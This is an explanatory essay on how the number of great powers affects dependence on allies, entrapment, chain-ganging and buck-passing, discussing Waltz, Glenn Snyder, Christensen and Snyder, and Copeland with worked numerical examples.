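# How the number of great powers shapes dependence on allies and chain-ganging

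## Great powers, poles, blocs and the two fears of an ally

In international relations, polarity means the number of great powers at one time. Since the 1960s, scholars have disagreed about how that number affects alliances. One school holds that states in a world of several great powers need their allies badly and can end up fighting their allies' wars, while the leaders of a two-power world can safely stay out. Its usual examples are 1914 and the Cold War. Europe had several great powers in 1914, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a general war within about a week. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only two great powers after 1945, never went to war with each other in four decades of rivalry. Scholars dispute whether the number of powers explains the difference, and the dispute depends on a few terms that writers often use loosely.

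### Anarchy and the count of great powers

The argument starts from anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A government has no police to call if a neighbour invades and no court that can make an ally keep a promise. States therefore look after their own defence, a condition that theorists call self-help. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built his theory on this condition, and his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the argument about two and many powers its best-known form. Writing after the Cold War, Waltz accepted that nuclear weapons had altered how some states protect themselves, but he still saw no authority above those states and still expected a change in the number of great powers to change how states find security.

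A great power, or pole, is a state whose capabilities put it in the top rank, so that its gain or loss shifts the balance of the whole system. Waltz ranked states on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. A state had to do well on all of these, so oil or a large army alone would not qualify it. He gave no formula for combining them, but he thought common sense could settle the count, which is about as hard as counting the major firms in an industry that a few firms dominate. His own count runs from 1700 to 1979, when he was writing.

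| Year | Number | Great powers on Waltz's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 7 | Ottoman Empire, Sweden, Netherlands, Spain, Austria, France, England |
| 1800 | 5 | Austria, France, Britain, Prussia, Russia |
| 1875 | 6 | Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Germany, Russia, Italy |
| 1910 | 8 | The six of 1875, with Japan and the United States |
| 1935 | 7 | France, Britain, Germany, Soviet Union, Italy, Japan, United States |
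| 1945 | 2 | United States, Soviet Union |

A system is multipolar if it has three or more great powers of roughly comparable strength, and bipolar if it has two, each far stronger than any third state. By Waltz's count, the world was multipolar for almost two and a half centuries and then became bipolar in a single step.

The list of great powers is less certain than it looks. Waltz adapted it from Quincy Wright's *A Study of War*, whose corresponding table records which powers fought in general wars between 1600 and 1941, and Wright gave no rule for what makes a war general. Italy in 1910 was much weaker than Germany. A test that required great powers to act well beyond their own region would exclude Austria-Hungary and perhaps Japan as well. Such corrections would reduce the figure for 1910 from eight to six or five, which is still multipolar, so they do little harm to an argument that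 rests mainly on the difference between two powers and more than two.

### Why two blocs are not two poles

A bloc is a group of allied states. Before the First World War, six of the eight great powers stood in two blocs: Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy in the Triple Alliance, and France, Russia and Britain in the Triple Entente. The system was still multipolar, because each of the six had its own army and its own quarrels, and could leave its bloc. Italy stayed neutral in August 1914, and in May 1915 it declared war on Austria-Hungary, its ally of more than thirty years.

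Such a move matters more in a system with several great powers than in one with two, as some invented figures show. If each of the six powers has a strength of 10, the blocs stand at 30 against 30. When one member switches sides, the balance becomes 20 against 40, and one bloc is twice as strong as the other. Suppose instead that there are two powers with a strength of 100, each with three followers of strength 10. The blocs then stand at 130 against 130, and when a follower switches sides, the balance becomes 120 against 140, an advantage of about a sixth. Both systems have two blocs, but only the second has two poles, which are so much stronger than their followers that no follower can change the balance much by leaving.

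### What an alliance promises

*High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026) defines an alliance roughly as a formal agreement between states to use military force, or to refrain from using it, in specified circumstances. This definition covers several kinds of pact. Members of an offence pact agree to attack together, while members of a defence pact agree to help one another against an unprovoked attack. A neutrality pact is a promise to stay out of a partner's war, a nonaggression pact is a promise not to attack the partner, and a consultation pact binds its members only to confer. Most of the argument about polarity concerns defence pacts.

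Even a strong defence pact leaves room for judgement. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding document, treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. It then commits each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. Governments also write limits into their treaties, for example by promising to fight only against a named enemy or only if the ally did not start the war.

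States in an entente deliberately promise less than this. They signal that they may help each other but do not formally pledge armed support. Britain had ententes with France and Russia before 1914, although France and Russia had a formal military alliance with each other. *Entente versus Alliance*, which mathematically models the choice between the two arrangements, treats the vagueness of an entente as useful because it leaves an adversary unsure that the partner will stay out and an ally unsure that it will join in. Terms for these looser ties are used inconsistently. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than 30 meanings of the word "alignment" in the literature.

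### The alliance security dilemma

Because nobody can enforce promises between states, a state has two fears about its ally. One is abandonment, the ally's failure to give support when it is needed. Rubin gives as examples France's failure to help Russia against Japan in 1904–05 and, more doubtfully, the failure of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty of the Americas, to help Argentina in 1982. The French case is doubtful too, since the Franco-Russian alliance was directed against Germany, not Japan. Fear of abandonment has grown among European members of NATO since Donald Trump returned to the American presidency in 2025. The opposite fear is that the ally will pull the state into a war over something the state does not care about.

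In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder explained how reducing one of these fears tends to increase the other. He credited the terms "abandonment" and "entrapment" to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). Snyder also extended the older idea of a security dilemma to allies. In a security dilemma, states that only want to be safe can make each other less safe, because none can be sure that the others' precautions are defensive.

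In the first of the two stages in Snyder's account, states decide whether to form alliances at all. He assumed that no state is aggressive but none can know the others' intentions, that the states are about equally strong, and that a modern war moves too fast for anyone to find allies after it begins. He thought this last assumption had held since about 1870. Under these conditions, all the states might be content without alliances, but each has reason to find a partner before its neighbours do, so they all end up allied. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory, in which each player's safest choice leads to a result that is worse for all.

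In the second stage, the alliance exists and each member must weigh both fears in deciding how firmly to support its partner. Firm support reassures the ally and lowers the risk that it will desert. It also makes the ally more willing to take chances, which raises the risk of entrapment, and it tends to close off other partnerships. Loose or conditional support has the opposite effects. The ally grows more careful because it may have to fight alone, but it also has more reason to look for a better partner. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) describe the same trade-off, so the basic idea has held up for four decades, though they say only that support can raise the risk of entrapment if the ally gets into a conflict.

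A state's policy towards its ally also affects its adversary. Firmness may deter an opponent that wants to expand, but it may frighten one that only wants to keep what it has. Conciliation may calm the frightened opponent but encourage the expansionist one, and a government usually does not know which kind it is facing. Snyder noted that it therefore has four aims at once, to restrain its ally without alienating it and to deter its opponent without provoking it. These aims call for different messages, because a vague commitment gives a state more leverage over its ally, while a clear one does more to deter its opponent. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in the years before 1914, understood that the tightening Entente was alarming Germany. On Snyder's reading, he could do little about it because a friendly move towards Berlin might have lost him France and Russia as partners.

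For simplicity, Snyder treated each state as a single rational actor and left out domestic politics. This limits his analysis, since governments often support allies, or fail to, because of parties and voters at home. The omission weakens predictions about how a particular government will resolve the trade-off more than it weakens the logic of the trade-off itself.

### What makes a state dependent

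Which fear is stronger depends on how much each partner needs the other. A state that cannot manage without its ally will worry mostly about abandonment and tolerate a good deal of recklessness. Snyder's *Alliance Politics*, published thirteen years after his article, developed the theory further with cases from 1879 to 1914. In that theory, a state's dependence has three components: how much help it needs, how far its ally meets that need, and what alternatives it has.

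Alliance dependence here means how much worse off a state would be if a given ally were defeated or changed sides. Suppose Northland has 60 divisions and its rival Eastland has 100. Northland's ally Southland supplies 30 of the 40 divisions it needs to draw level. If Northland could replace 20 of those 30 by calling up more of its own citizens or finding another partner, losing Southland would leave it only 10 divisions weaker. If it couldn't replace any, it would be 30 weaker. It would be worse off still if Southland changed sides, or if Eastland conquered Southland and took over its forces, because the balance would shift from 90 divisions against 100 to 60 against 130.

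Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in one's own defence, from indirect dependence, the need to keep the ally out of an enemy's hands. He argued that Germany before 1914 could hold its own against Russia as long as Russia had not already conquered Austria-Hungary. Germany so had a strong interest in Austria-Hungary's survival even when it did not need Austrian troops. In general, the stronger partner depends less on its ally directly but more indirectly. NATO during the Cold War was an extreme case. Western Europe relied on American protection, while the United States did not need Europe for its own defence but did want to keep Soviet power from spreading there. This indirect dependence complicates any claim that a superpower can do without its allies.

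Dependence also determines which ally can make demands. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its tie with Britain by getting a firmer commitment from Britain. According to Snyder, this was because France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than France needed Britain.

### Entanglement, entrapment and chain-ganging

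Writers use several terms, not always consistently, for the ways a state can be drawn into an ally's war. Snyder used "entrapment" for any case in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part. Later writers, including Tongfi Kim in a 2011 article, have preferred "entanglement" for the broad category and kept "entrapment" for a narrower one. The narrower usage is clearer. Northland and its neighbours can illustrate each term.

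*Entanglement* occurs when an alliance draws a state into a conflict that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose Eastland seizes a small island from Southland, which has done nothing to provoke it. Northland has no interest in the island, but it goes to war because it has signed a defence pact with Southland and its other allies will notice if it breaks its word.

*Entrapment* is entanglement caused by an ally's reckless conduct. This time Southland, sure of Northland's backing, sinks Eastland's patrol boats near the island and turns down an offer of mediation. Eastland attacks, and Northland has to choose between fighting for a cause it thinks foolish and deserting its ally.

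*Chain-ganging* means joining an ally's war whatever its cause, because the ally's defeat would cripple one's own security. Northland looks at the figures and sees that if Southland falls it will face 130 divisions with 60. It fights at once. It would do so if Southland had started the war, and it might do so if there were no treaty. (Whether a state in this position really joins in, or leaves the fighting to others, depends on further conditions, such as whether attack looks easier than defence.)

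The cases can overlap, since a reckless ally's defeat might also be a disaster. They still differ in what would prevent the war. A narrower treaty might have kept Northland out of the island dispute, and a credible threat to withhold support might have stopped Southland from sinking the boats. Neither would help much against chain-ganging, because there the pressure to join the war comes from the distribution of strength.

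Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones, because states rarely fight only for an ally's interests. In *How to entrap your protector*, Onea (2024) proposes testing whether the stronger state would have fought without its partner's efforts to bring it in. Onea applies this test to the crisis of 1853 and argues that the Ottoman Empire worked to draw a reluctant Britain into what became the Crimean War. Onea classifies an ally that takes risks because it assumes it will get help as a case of entanglement, and reserves "classic entrapment" for an ally that expects a refusal and sets out to overcome it. Under the definitions above, both allies are reckless and both cases count as entrapment.

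How often scholars find entrapment depends on how they define it. Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth, whom Onea quotes among the sceptics, think it "nearly impossible to find a clear case of entrapment actually occurring". David Edelstein and Joshua Shifrinson reply that rational states do not fight wars flatly against their own interests, so a test that demands such a war rules out entrapment by definition. This reply has some merit, but under a looser test almost any war fought on an ally's side could count as entrapment. Entanglement is also hard to identify. Michael Beckley, in work discussed in a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, asks how far American alliances draw the United States into wars "it would otherwise avoid", a question that requires a judgement about what the country would have done without those alliances.

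Does the number of great powers change how much states depend on their allies, and does that dependence cause wars or make them spread? Snyder thought that the number does matter, and that the alliance dilemma is more severe in a multipolar system than in a bipolar one. Even if he is right, the second question remains open, because a state that needs its ally may have more reason to hold it back. Strategists disagree even about a single country. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that some expect American commitments to make allies reckless, while others reply that the United States keeps its own interests in view and restrains them.

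## Why allies matter more when there are several great powers

Waltz first linked the importance of allies to the number of great powers in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), when many scholars thought two hostile superpowers were more dangerous than a shifting balance among several powers. He reworked the argument in *Theory of International Politics*, where chapter 7 covers economic effects and chapter 8 covers military effects, and restated it briefly in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988).

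Waltz's claim is about tendencies, and he did not claim to explain why any particular war broke out. He treated states as single actors that want at least to survive, and asked how the number of great powers affects what they do. An economist can similarly ask how firms behave in a market with two sellers or with eight, without knowing who runs them.

### The argument in steps

1. Where several powers are nearly equal, none can be sure of matching a hostile coalition alone, so each looks for allies.
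2. Each ally then supplies a large part of its side's strength. If it lost a war or changed sides, the balance would move sharply against its former partners.
3. The partners therefore cannot discipline it. The obvious punishment for a reckless ally is to leave it to its fate, but its defeat would endanger them too.
4. In a crisis, the weaker or more adventurous partner tends to set the policy of the whole side, because the others have to follow.
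5. Where there are two powers, each far stronger than any third state, neither can find an ally big enough to make up for a serious weakness. Each matches the other mainly by its own efforts.
6. Losing an ally then changes little, so a leader can overrule its followers and plan its strategy around its main rival.

Waltz illustrated the first four steps with 1914, when in his view Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary, and the last two with the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States opposed Britain and France.

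He argued that the fourth step holds only if the rival blocs look closely balanced and the dispute is over something important. If one bloc is much stronger, or the quarrel is minor, a member can refuse to help its partner without risking its own destruction. Having several great powers is therefore not enough for a reckless ally to draw its partners into war.

The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument. Among equals, an adventurous ally needs its cautious partner at least as much as the partner needs it, so the partner could refuse to help before the ally goes to war. That refusal might restrain the ally, unless the ally guesses that carrying it out would be too dangerous for the partner. Once the ally has gone to war, its partner must either fight now or face the same enemies later with less help. The fourth step therefore holds only if the ally either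 goes to war without warning its partner or does not believe the partner's warnings.

Waltz also described a paradox: states that can change partners easily have less freedom to choose their own policies. A government in a system of five powers has to keep its present allies and attract possible new ones, so it shapes its strategy to please both, and often ends up with the least that all of them will accept. With only two superpowers, the followers of each have few alternatives, since the only other leader is the enemy. Alignments become rigid, and each leader can decide its strategy without courting anyone.

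These two descriptions of a multipolar system are hard to reconcile. An ally that can be replaced is not indispensable, and Snyder counted a state's alternatives among the things that reduce its dependence. Allies become both hard to control and hard to replace only when the other strong states have already taken sides, as most of Europe's had by 1914. Before states take sides, a power with three possible partners might be quite free to drop a reckless one.

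### Internal and external balancing

A state can counter a rival's strength by building up its own, such as with more factories, conscripts and missiles (internal balancing), or by gaining allies, such as through a defence pact (external balancing). Waltz noted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that states rely on both when there are more than two great powers. With only two, external balancing loses most of its value because no third state is strong enough to close a large gap between them.

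In his 1979 book, Waltz called internal balancing more reliable and precise than external balancing. A government controls its own army but has to ask for an ally's help. A coalition's strength is also harder to judge than a single rival's, because a government must estimate every member's forces, then guess which members will fight and how well they will fight together. When there are only two superpowers, each can concentrate on the other's forces.

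Even so, the superpowers made large errors about each other. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. In 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of national output that the Soviet Union spent on defence. Secrecy caused many of these errors, and it can do so with any number of great powers. Having only two mainly removes a different source of uncertainty, which is doubt about which side a major state will fight on.

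### How much one ally matters

An invented example, not taken from Waltz, shows how large the difference in dependence can be. Suppose that two worlds each have a total capability of 220. One has two superpowers of 100 each, and each superpower has one ally of 10. The other has four powers of 55 each, allied two against two. In both worlds, each side starts with 110, half the total, and then loses one ally.

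| | Two superpowers with small allies | Four equal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of each side | 100 + 10 | 55 + 55 |
| Share of total before the loss | 50% | 50% |
| Share if the rival absorbs the ally | 45.5% | 25% |
| Share if the ally collapses and the rival gains nothing | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Rival side's strength after absorbing the ally | 1.2 times the survivor's | 3 times the survivor's |
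| Growth the survivor needs to draw level again | 20% | 200% |

When the rival absorbs the ally, the total stays at 220, so the losing side's share falls by the ally's share of the system. Dependence on an ally can therefore be written as *D = a / T*, where *a* is the ally's strength and *T* is the total. The superpower's dependence is 10/220, or about 4.5 percentage points, and that of one of the four equals is 55/220, or 25 points. The rival gains what the other side loses, so the gap between the two sides grows by twice that amount.

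The last row of the table shows how dependence relates to internal balancing. A superpower that loses its ally can match its rival by increasing its own strength by a fifth, which is expensive but possible over some years. One of the four equal powers would have to triple its strength while facing an enemy three times its size, so it has a much stronger reason to fight before its ally falls.

The example treats strength as a single quantity and assumes that a conqueror can use everything it captures. In practice, occupied countries resist and their armies dissolve. If the rival could use only half of the captured strength, the survivor's share would be 46.5% in the two-power world and 28.6% in the four-power world. The losses would be a little smaller, but the contrast between the two worlds would remain.

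### Miscalculation and overreaction

Waltz's preference for two powers did not rest on allies alone. Waltz's 1964 essay gave four reasons why a two-power system should hold together:

- The rivals compete everywhere, so there is no neglected periphery where one can expand unopposed.
- They compete in many fields at once, including economic growth and technology as well as territory.
- Constant pressure and repeated crises keep them alert.
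- They are so much stronger than other states that they can absorb changes elsewhere, including the loss of allies.

The first three reasons concern attention. With several great powers, each may be unsure who threatens it and who will deal with the threat. An expanding state can exploit this uncertainty by pushing hard enough to gain something but not hard enough to unite its opponents. Waltz thought that Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and Hitler had both hoped their opponents would not unite. With two powers, each tends to see the other's gain as its own loss and to respond quickly. Waltz thought Harry Truman could not dismiss Korea in 1950 as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938, by calling it a faraway country about which the British knew nothing.

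For this reason, Waltz worried more about a lack of crises than about crises themselves. A crisis occurs when one state tries to change something and another resists, so if interests clash without a crisis, nobody may be resisting. He saw the early Cold War as a series of such responses. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, an American promise to help states resist communist pressure, and the plan for a West German government led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

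Governments in a multipolar system typically miscalculate, misjudging who will oppose them or failing to oppose a threat in time, while those in a bipolar system typically overreact, treating distant or minor events as threats. Waltz thought overreaction the lesser evil because it costs "only money for unnecessary arms" and perhaps leads to some limited wars, while miscalculation can let events escalate into war between the great powers. He also expected bipolar systems to correct themselves to some extent, because each of the two dominant states has a great deal to lose from a rash move and can see clearly who would respond.

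Waltz's ranking of these dangers depends on whose losses count. The Korean War killed more than two million people and was limited only from the superpowers' point of view. Waltz's preference makes sense if the aim is to avoid general war between great powers, but a Korean or Vietnamese observer could reasonably rank the dangers differently. Overreaction could also lead to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes on the Soviet missile sites, not knowing that the Soviet Union had already placed short-range nuclear weapons on the island.

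Korea also shows that leaders can miscalculate even when there are only two great powers. Stalin approved the North Korean attack in 1950 after persuading himself that the United States would probably not intervene. In Waltz's defense, the American response came within days, and the two superpowers kept their fighting limited. But before the attack, it was less clear who would defend South Korea than his account of a two-power world suggests.

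A further difficulty is that "stability" has two meanings. In 1964, Waltz used it both for a system's survival and for peace among its members. By 1979, he had separated them, calling a system stable if it stayed anarchic and the number of great powers did not change in any important way. *Unrest Assured*, an article on whether a world with a single great power is peaceful, quotes his later admission that the 1964 essay had confused the two ideas. The two meanings give opposite results, because the multipolar system lasted about five times as long as the bipolar one but went through many great-power wars, while the bipolar system ended without one. Since the record so far favours several powers if stability means durability, the argument about allies can only be about peace.

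### What the spending shares measure

Waltz compared defence budgets for 1976 to show how little the superpowers needed their allies. The United States accounted for about 75% of NATO's spending, and the Soviet Union for well over 90% of the Warsaw Pact's. In the invented example, a superpower provides 91% of its side's strength, and one of four equal powers provides 50%. The Soviet share was therefore close to the two-power case, while the American share was roughly midway between the two-power and four-power cases.

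The American share has since fallen. *NATO defense spending projected to top $1.8T in 2026* (Donmez, 2026) reports NATO's estimate that the United States will spend $1.03 trillion of a total of more than $1.8 trillion this year, about 57%. Most of the recent change comes from its allies. According to The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты*, a Russian-language summary of the same estimates, core defence spending by Canada and the European members will rise from $372 billion in 2022 to $634 billion in 2026, while American spending rises from $780 billion to $850 billion. (These sums seem to be in 2021 prices, which would explain why the American figure is below $1.03 trillion.) On those numbers, the American share was still about 68% in 2022. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) puts the increase by Canada and the European members at nearly 20% in 2025 alone. The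 Soviet figure has no present-day counterpart because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991.

The United States accounts for 57% of NATO spending, and the other 43% is split among 31 countries rather than held by one near-equal partner. Germany, the second-largest spender, will spend about $147 billion in 2026 by Donmez's account, which is around 8% of the NATO total and a seventh of the American figure. The United States could lose any one ally without a large change in the alliance's combined budget, so Waltz's point about disciplining a single follower still applies. Losing all of them at once would remove 43% of that budget, and the 1976 figures were already consistent with that concern.

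Defence budgets also measure only what allies contribute, not what an enemy would gain by controlling them. Airforce Technology, drawing on NATO's annual report for 2025, gives the United States 60% of the alliance's defence spending but only 52% of its combined economic output. The other allies therefore have a larger share of NATO's output than of its defence spending. This matters for indirect dependence, in Snyder's sense, because an enemy that controlled the allies would gain their economies. In the late 1940s, the American diplomat George Kennan counted five centres of industrial and military power in the world, of which the Soviet Union held one. He wanted above all to keep it from gaining the others, which included Britain, the Rhineland and Japan.

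### Number or self-sufficiency?

The argument so far has moved between the number of great powers and how self-sufficient each one is. Waltz separated the two in economic matters, writing in 1979 that economic interdependence varies with the size of the great powers, and not necessarily with their number. In his 1988 restatement, he connected size to number by noting that great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them. A larger state has a greater variety of resources at home, and the United States and the Soviet Union did proportionately less of their business abroad than Britain, France and Germany had done at their height. He thought this left the two superpowers with fewer occasions for dispute.

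In military matters, he tied number and dependence together more closely. Part of this tie comes from the definition of bipolarity. A system counts as bipolar only if each of two powers is far stronger than any third state, so we would already expect the two to manage without a third state's help. The claim is informative about actual systems with two leading states only if they meet that condition.

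Changing one property at a time helps to separate the effect of the number of leading powers from the effect of their lead over their allies. Suppose first that there are two leading powers of 70, each with an ally of 40. The total is still 220, but if the rival absorbs one side's ally, that side's share drops from 50% to 31.8%. The loss is 18 points, much nearer to the 25 points of the four-power world than to the 4.5 points of the superpower world. Anyone who objects that this system is not truly bipolar, because a state of 70 is not far stronger than a state of 40, concedes that the size of the lead frees the leaders from their allies, rather than the fact that there are two of them.

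Suppose there are four equal powers, each with nuclear weapons it can be sure of using after an attack. An ally's defeat would still be a setback, but the survivor's safety would no longer depend on its share of total strength. French strategists argued in the 1960s that a middle-sized state could deter a far stronger one by threatening more damage than conquering it would be worth. If they were right, each of the four powers could be nearly as independent of allies as a superpower.

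The system of 1910 offers a rough historical check. Of the eight great powers on Waltz's list, the United States was rich, spanned a continent and had an ocean on either side. It had no allies and stayed out of the European war until April 1917. Russia also spanned a continent, but it relied on French loans and needed the French army to keep part of Germany's forces in the west. The number of great powers was the same for both countries, so wealth and geography better explain why Russia needed an ally so much more than the United States did.

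In Waltz's argument, therefore, how much a great power depends on allies seems to be determined mainly by how self-sufficient it is. The number of great powers matters indirectly, because dividing the same total resources among fewer states makes each of them larger. Waltz still had a reason to emphasize number. He wanted a theory of the system as a whole, and the number of great powers is a property of the system, while self-sufficiency varies from state to state. Number also matters more in his argument about miscalculation, because even four self-sufficient powers would have to work out which of the others was the main threat and who would oppose it, while two powers would already know.

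### Copeland's objection

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, challenged the idea that two-power systems are stable in a 1996 article and developed his alternative in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He objected that confidence in their stability rested on a single case, the Cold War. He also argued that such systems remove an important restraint on starting a war.

In Copeland's theory, a great power that expects to decline may prefer to fight while it is still strong rather than face a stronger rival later. In a multipolar system, the other great powers may join forces against it, and even if they stay out, a long war could leave it weaker than they are. It is therefore unlikely to attack unless it is clearly stronger than each of them. In a bipolar system, it has only one equal to defeat and no third great power could profit from the war, so it may attack even if it is no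 stronger than its rival.

He looked for evidence in earlier pairs of leading powers: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century. All three pairs fought major wars. If these systems were bipolar, the Cold War is the only one of four cases in which the two leading powers did not fight a major war against each other.

Copeland's mechanism is compatible with Waltz's reasoning about allies, since a two-power world could have fewer wars that begin with an ally's quarrel and more that begin with the leading power's fear of decline. But it undercuts the conclusion that two powers are safer overall, because it identifies a cause of war that has little to do with allies.

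A defender of Waltz can reply that the older cases do not fit his definition. Thucydides reports that Corcyra, a Greek island state, had 120 warships when Athens had about 300. In 433 BC, Athens made a defensive alliance with Corcyra, partly to keep Corinth, an ally of Sparta, from gaining its fleet. A navy two-fifths the size of Athens' own was a significant addition, so Athens was in something like the position that Waltz associated with several great powers.

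The reply saves the definition, but only by appealing to how much the leading states needed others, which again makes self-sufficiency the deciding property. It also removes one of the few older cases that could test the theory. The Cold War is not a sufficient test by itself, because both leading powers had nuclear weapons for all but its first four years. Waltz himself later credited the long peace to those weapons as well as to bipolarity.

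## When a state follows a reckless ally and when it leaves the fighting to others

In the summer of 1914, most of Europe's great powers joined their allies' war within days. In the late 1930s, several of the same powers let Germany take one country after another while each hoped that somebody else would stop it. Waltz traced both failures to multipolarity, and Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, saw a problem in that. A theory that allows for both cannot tell a government which of the two mistakes it is about to make. (The second author is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who analysed the alliance security dilemma.)

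One mistake is chain-ganging, in which a state follows a reckless ally into war. The other is buck-passing, in which it leaves others to stop a common threat. Both follow from Waltz's premises. When powers are nearly equal, a state may rush to defend an ally because losing it would be dangerous. But it may also wait, because the other powers are strong enough to resist an aggressor without its help.

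Waltz could answer that his theory was about systems, and that both mistakes, following a reckless ally and leaving the fighting to others, make a multipolar system less stable. Christensen and Snyder largely accepted this answer, but pointed out that Waltz also held that states learn from what the system rewards and punishes, and so come to behave in similar ways. If the system pushes states equally towards two opposite policies, it is hard to see what they would learn.

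Waltz's account of bipolarity seems to have the same problem, since he thought a superpower could safely ignore small allies but would tend to overreact to distant threats. Christensen and Snyder, however, thought bipolarity gave one clear answer. A superpower should spend on a small ally's defence only in proportion to what the superpower itself might lose, which is never much. When the superpowers did more, Christensen and Snyder blamed mistaken beliefs and domestic politics. This makes the theory's prediction definite, but it leaves much Cold War behaviour for other factors to explain.

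### The perceived offence-defence balance

Christensen and Snyder took their missing variable from Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who had argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. Barry Posen had already suggested, in one paragraph of *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), that this variable might distinguish the 1910s from the 1930s, and Christensen and Snyder worked out the reasoning.

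If leaders think attack is easy, they expect an ally to collapse within weeks unless help arrives at once. They therefore promise support in advance, attach few conditions to it and plan to fight at full strength from the first day. If they think defence is strong, they have reason to wait. The ally can probably hold out alone, and if it does fall, their own intact forces will face an exhausted victor.

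They show the result in a two-by-two figure, with the number of great powers on one axis and beliefs about attack and defence on the other.

| | Leaders think defence has the advantage | Leaders think attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar system | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| Bipolar system | Neither | Neither |

The columns refer to beliefs because, on Christensen and Snyder's reading, leaders before both world wars had the balance between attack and defence almost exactly wrong. Firepower and trenches favoured the defender in 1914, but general staffs expected quick victories. By the late 1930s conditions had become much better for the attacker, but most governments expected another stalemate. A theory based on the real balance would have predicted buck-passing in 1914 and chain-ganging in 1939.

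They offered two explanations for these errors without choosing between them. One is that leaders generalize from the last major war. Europe's wars before 1914 had often been short, but the war of 1914–18 was long. The other is that armies tend to prefer offensive plans when they control military planning, while civilians who want to keep out of a war look for reasons to trust in defence.

They argued that the relative size of the endangered ally did not explain the difference, because Austria-Hungary mattered no more to the European military balance in 1914 than Czechoslovakia did in 1938. This is a generous estimate of Czechoslovakia's importance. Waltz never counted it as a great power, although it had 34 good divisions and a large arms industry.

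The argument also depends on a chequerboard map, where neighbours are enemies and an enemy's neighbour is a friend. France and Russia lay on opposite sides of Germany, so each could relieve the other by attacking Germany from behind. Christensen and Snyder expected the theory to be less useful where sea and air power matter more than armies, as in East Asia.

Two later exchanges clarified what the theory claims. The political scientist John Vasquez treated this kind of repair as a sign of a failing research programme. Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, replied that their version explained more than the original, added little to it and did not contradict its core. This is a fair defence of the theory's logic, but they chose the variable knowing how both cases had turned out, so the two world wars illustrate the theory better than they test it.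 Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, later rejected chain-ganging as a cause of war. In their reply, *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder said they had explained why wars spread across Europe and had not tried to explain why they broke out.

### When joining is worth the cost

The worlds of 220 units can show how the number of powers and the strength of attack interact. As before, a state's share of the total falls by *D = a / T* if its rival absorbs its ally. Let the whole balance be worth 100 to the state, so that each percentage point of share is worth 1. Let *p* be the chance that the ally falls without help. Suppose fighting brings a loss of 10 and help always saves the ally. The expected loss from standing aside is then 100 × *p* × *D*, and the state should join the war if this is more than 10.

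A *p* of 0.9 means attack looks easy, and a *p* of 0.2 means defence looks strong. The middle row of the table uses the intermediate case of two leaders of 70, each with an ally of 40.

| | Cost if the ally falls | Cost of standing aside at *p* = 0.9 | Cost of standing aside at *p* = 0.2 | Chance of collapse above which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal powers | 25 | 22.5 | 5 | 0.40 |
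| Two leaders of 70 with allies of 40 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| Two superpowers with small allies | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | None |

In the four-power world, the state joins when it thinks attack is easy and waits when it thinks defence is strong. A superpower does not need to join in either case, because even if it were certain to lose its ally, its loss would be only 4.5. These results match Christensen and Snyder's figure, but the middle row matches less well because two leaders with strong allies behave much like the four equals.

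With the same figures, a state that believes *p* is 0.9 when it is really 0.2 fights and loses 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. A state that believes *p* is 0.2 when it is really 0.9 stays out and accepts an expected loss of 22.5, which it could have prevented by fighting at a loss of 10. The second error is worse on these numbers, but that depends on holding the loss from fighting at 10, and governments that misjudge how easily armies can advance will probably misjudge the losses from fighting as well.

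The example leaves out several factors. Help may fail. If it only reduces the chance of collapse from 0.9 to 0.6, it saves the state 7.5 and is not worth 10. An enemy may also lose much of its own strength in winning, which makes waiting more attractive than it appears in the table. And the state may have treaty promises to keep, or voters who will not let it act on this calculation.

Stronger defences can also raise or lower the cost of fighting. Posen noted that a defensive advantage makes war long and expensive, which makes waiting more tempting. But strong defences at home can make it safer to get involved. If they cut the cost of fighting from 10 to 4, a state in the four-power world should join even when *p* is 0.2.

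Finally, the example has only one ally and one decision. Suppose the ally's 55 units belonged instead to five small states of 11 each, and an aggressor attacked them one at a time. At a *p* of 0.9, the expected loss from standing aside would be 4.5 each time, which is too small to justify a war. After five decisions the expected loss would total 22.5, the same as from abandoning the one large ally, which was worth defending.

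### Buck-passing in the 1930s

According to Christensen and Snyder, the caution of Hitler's opponents let him attack isolated victims one at a time, and each conquest gave him resources for the next. By 1941, about 40% of Germany's steel came from outside its 1937 borders. As evidence for why the other powers waited, Christensen and Snyder cite what leaders in Moscow, Paris and London expected a war to be like.

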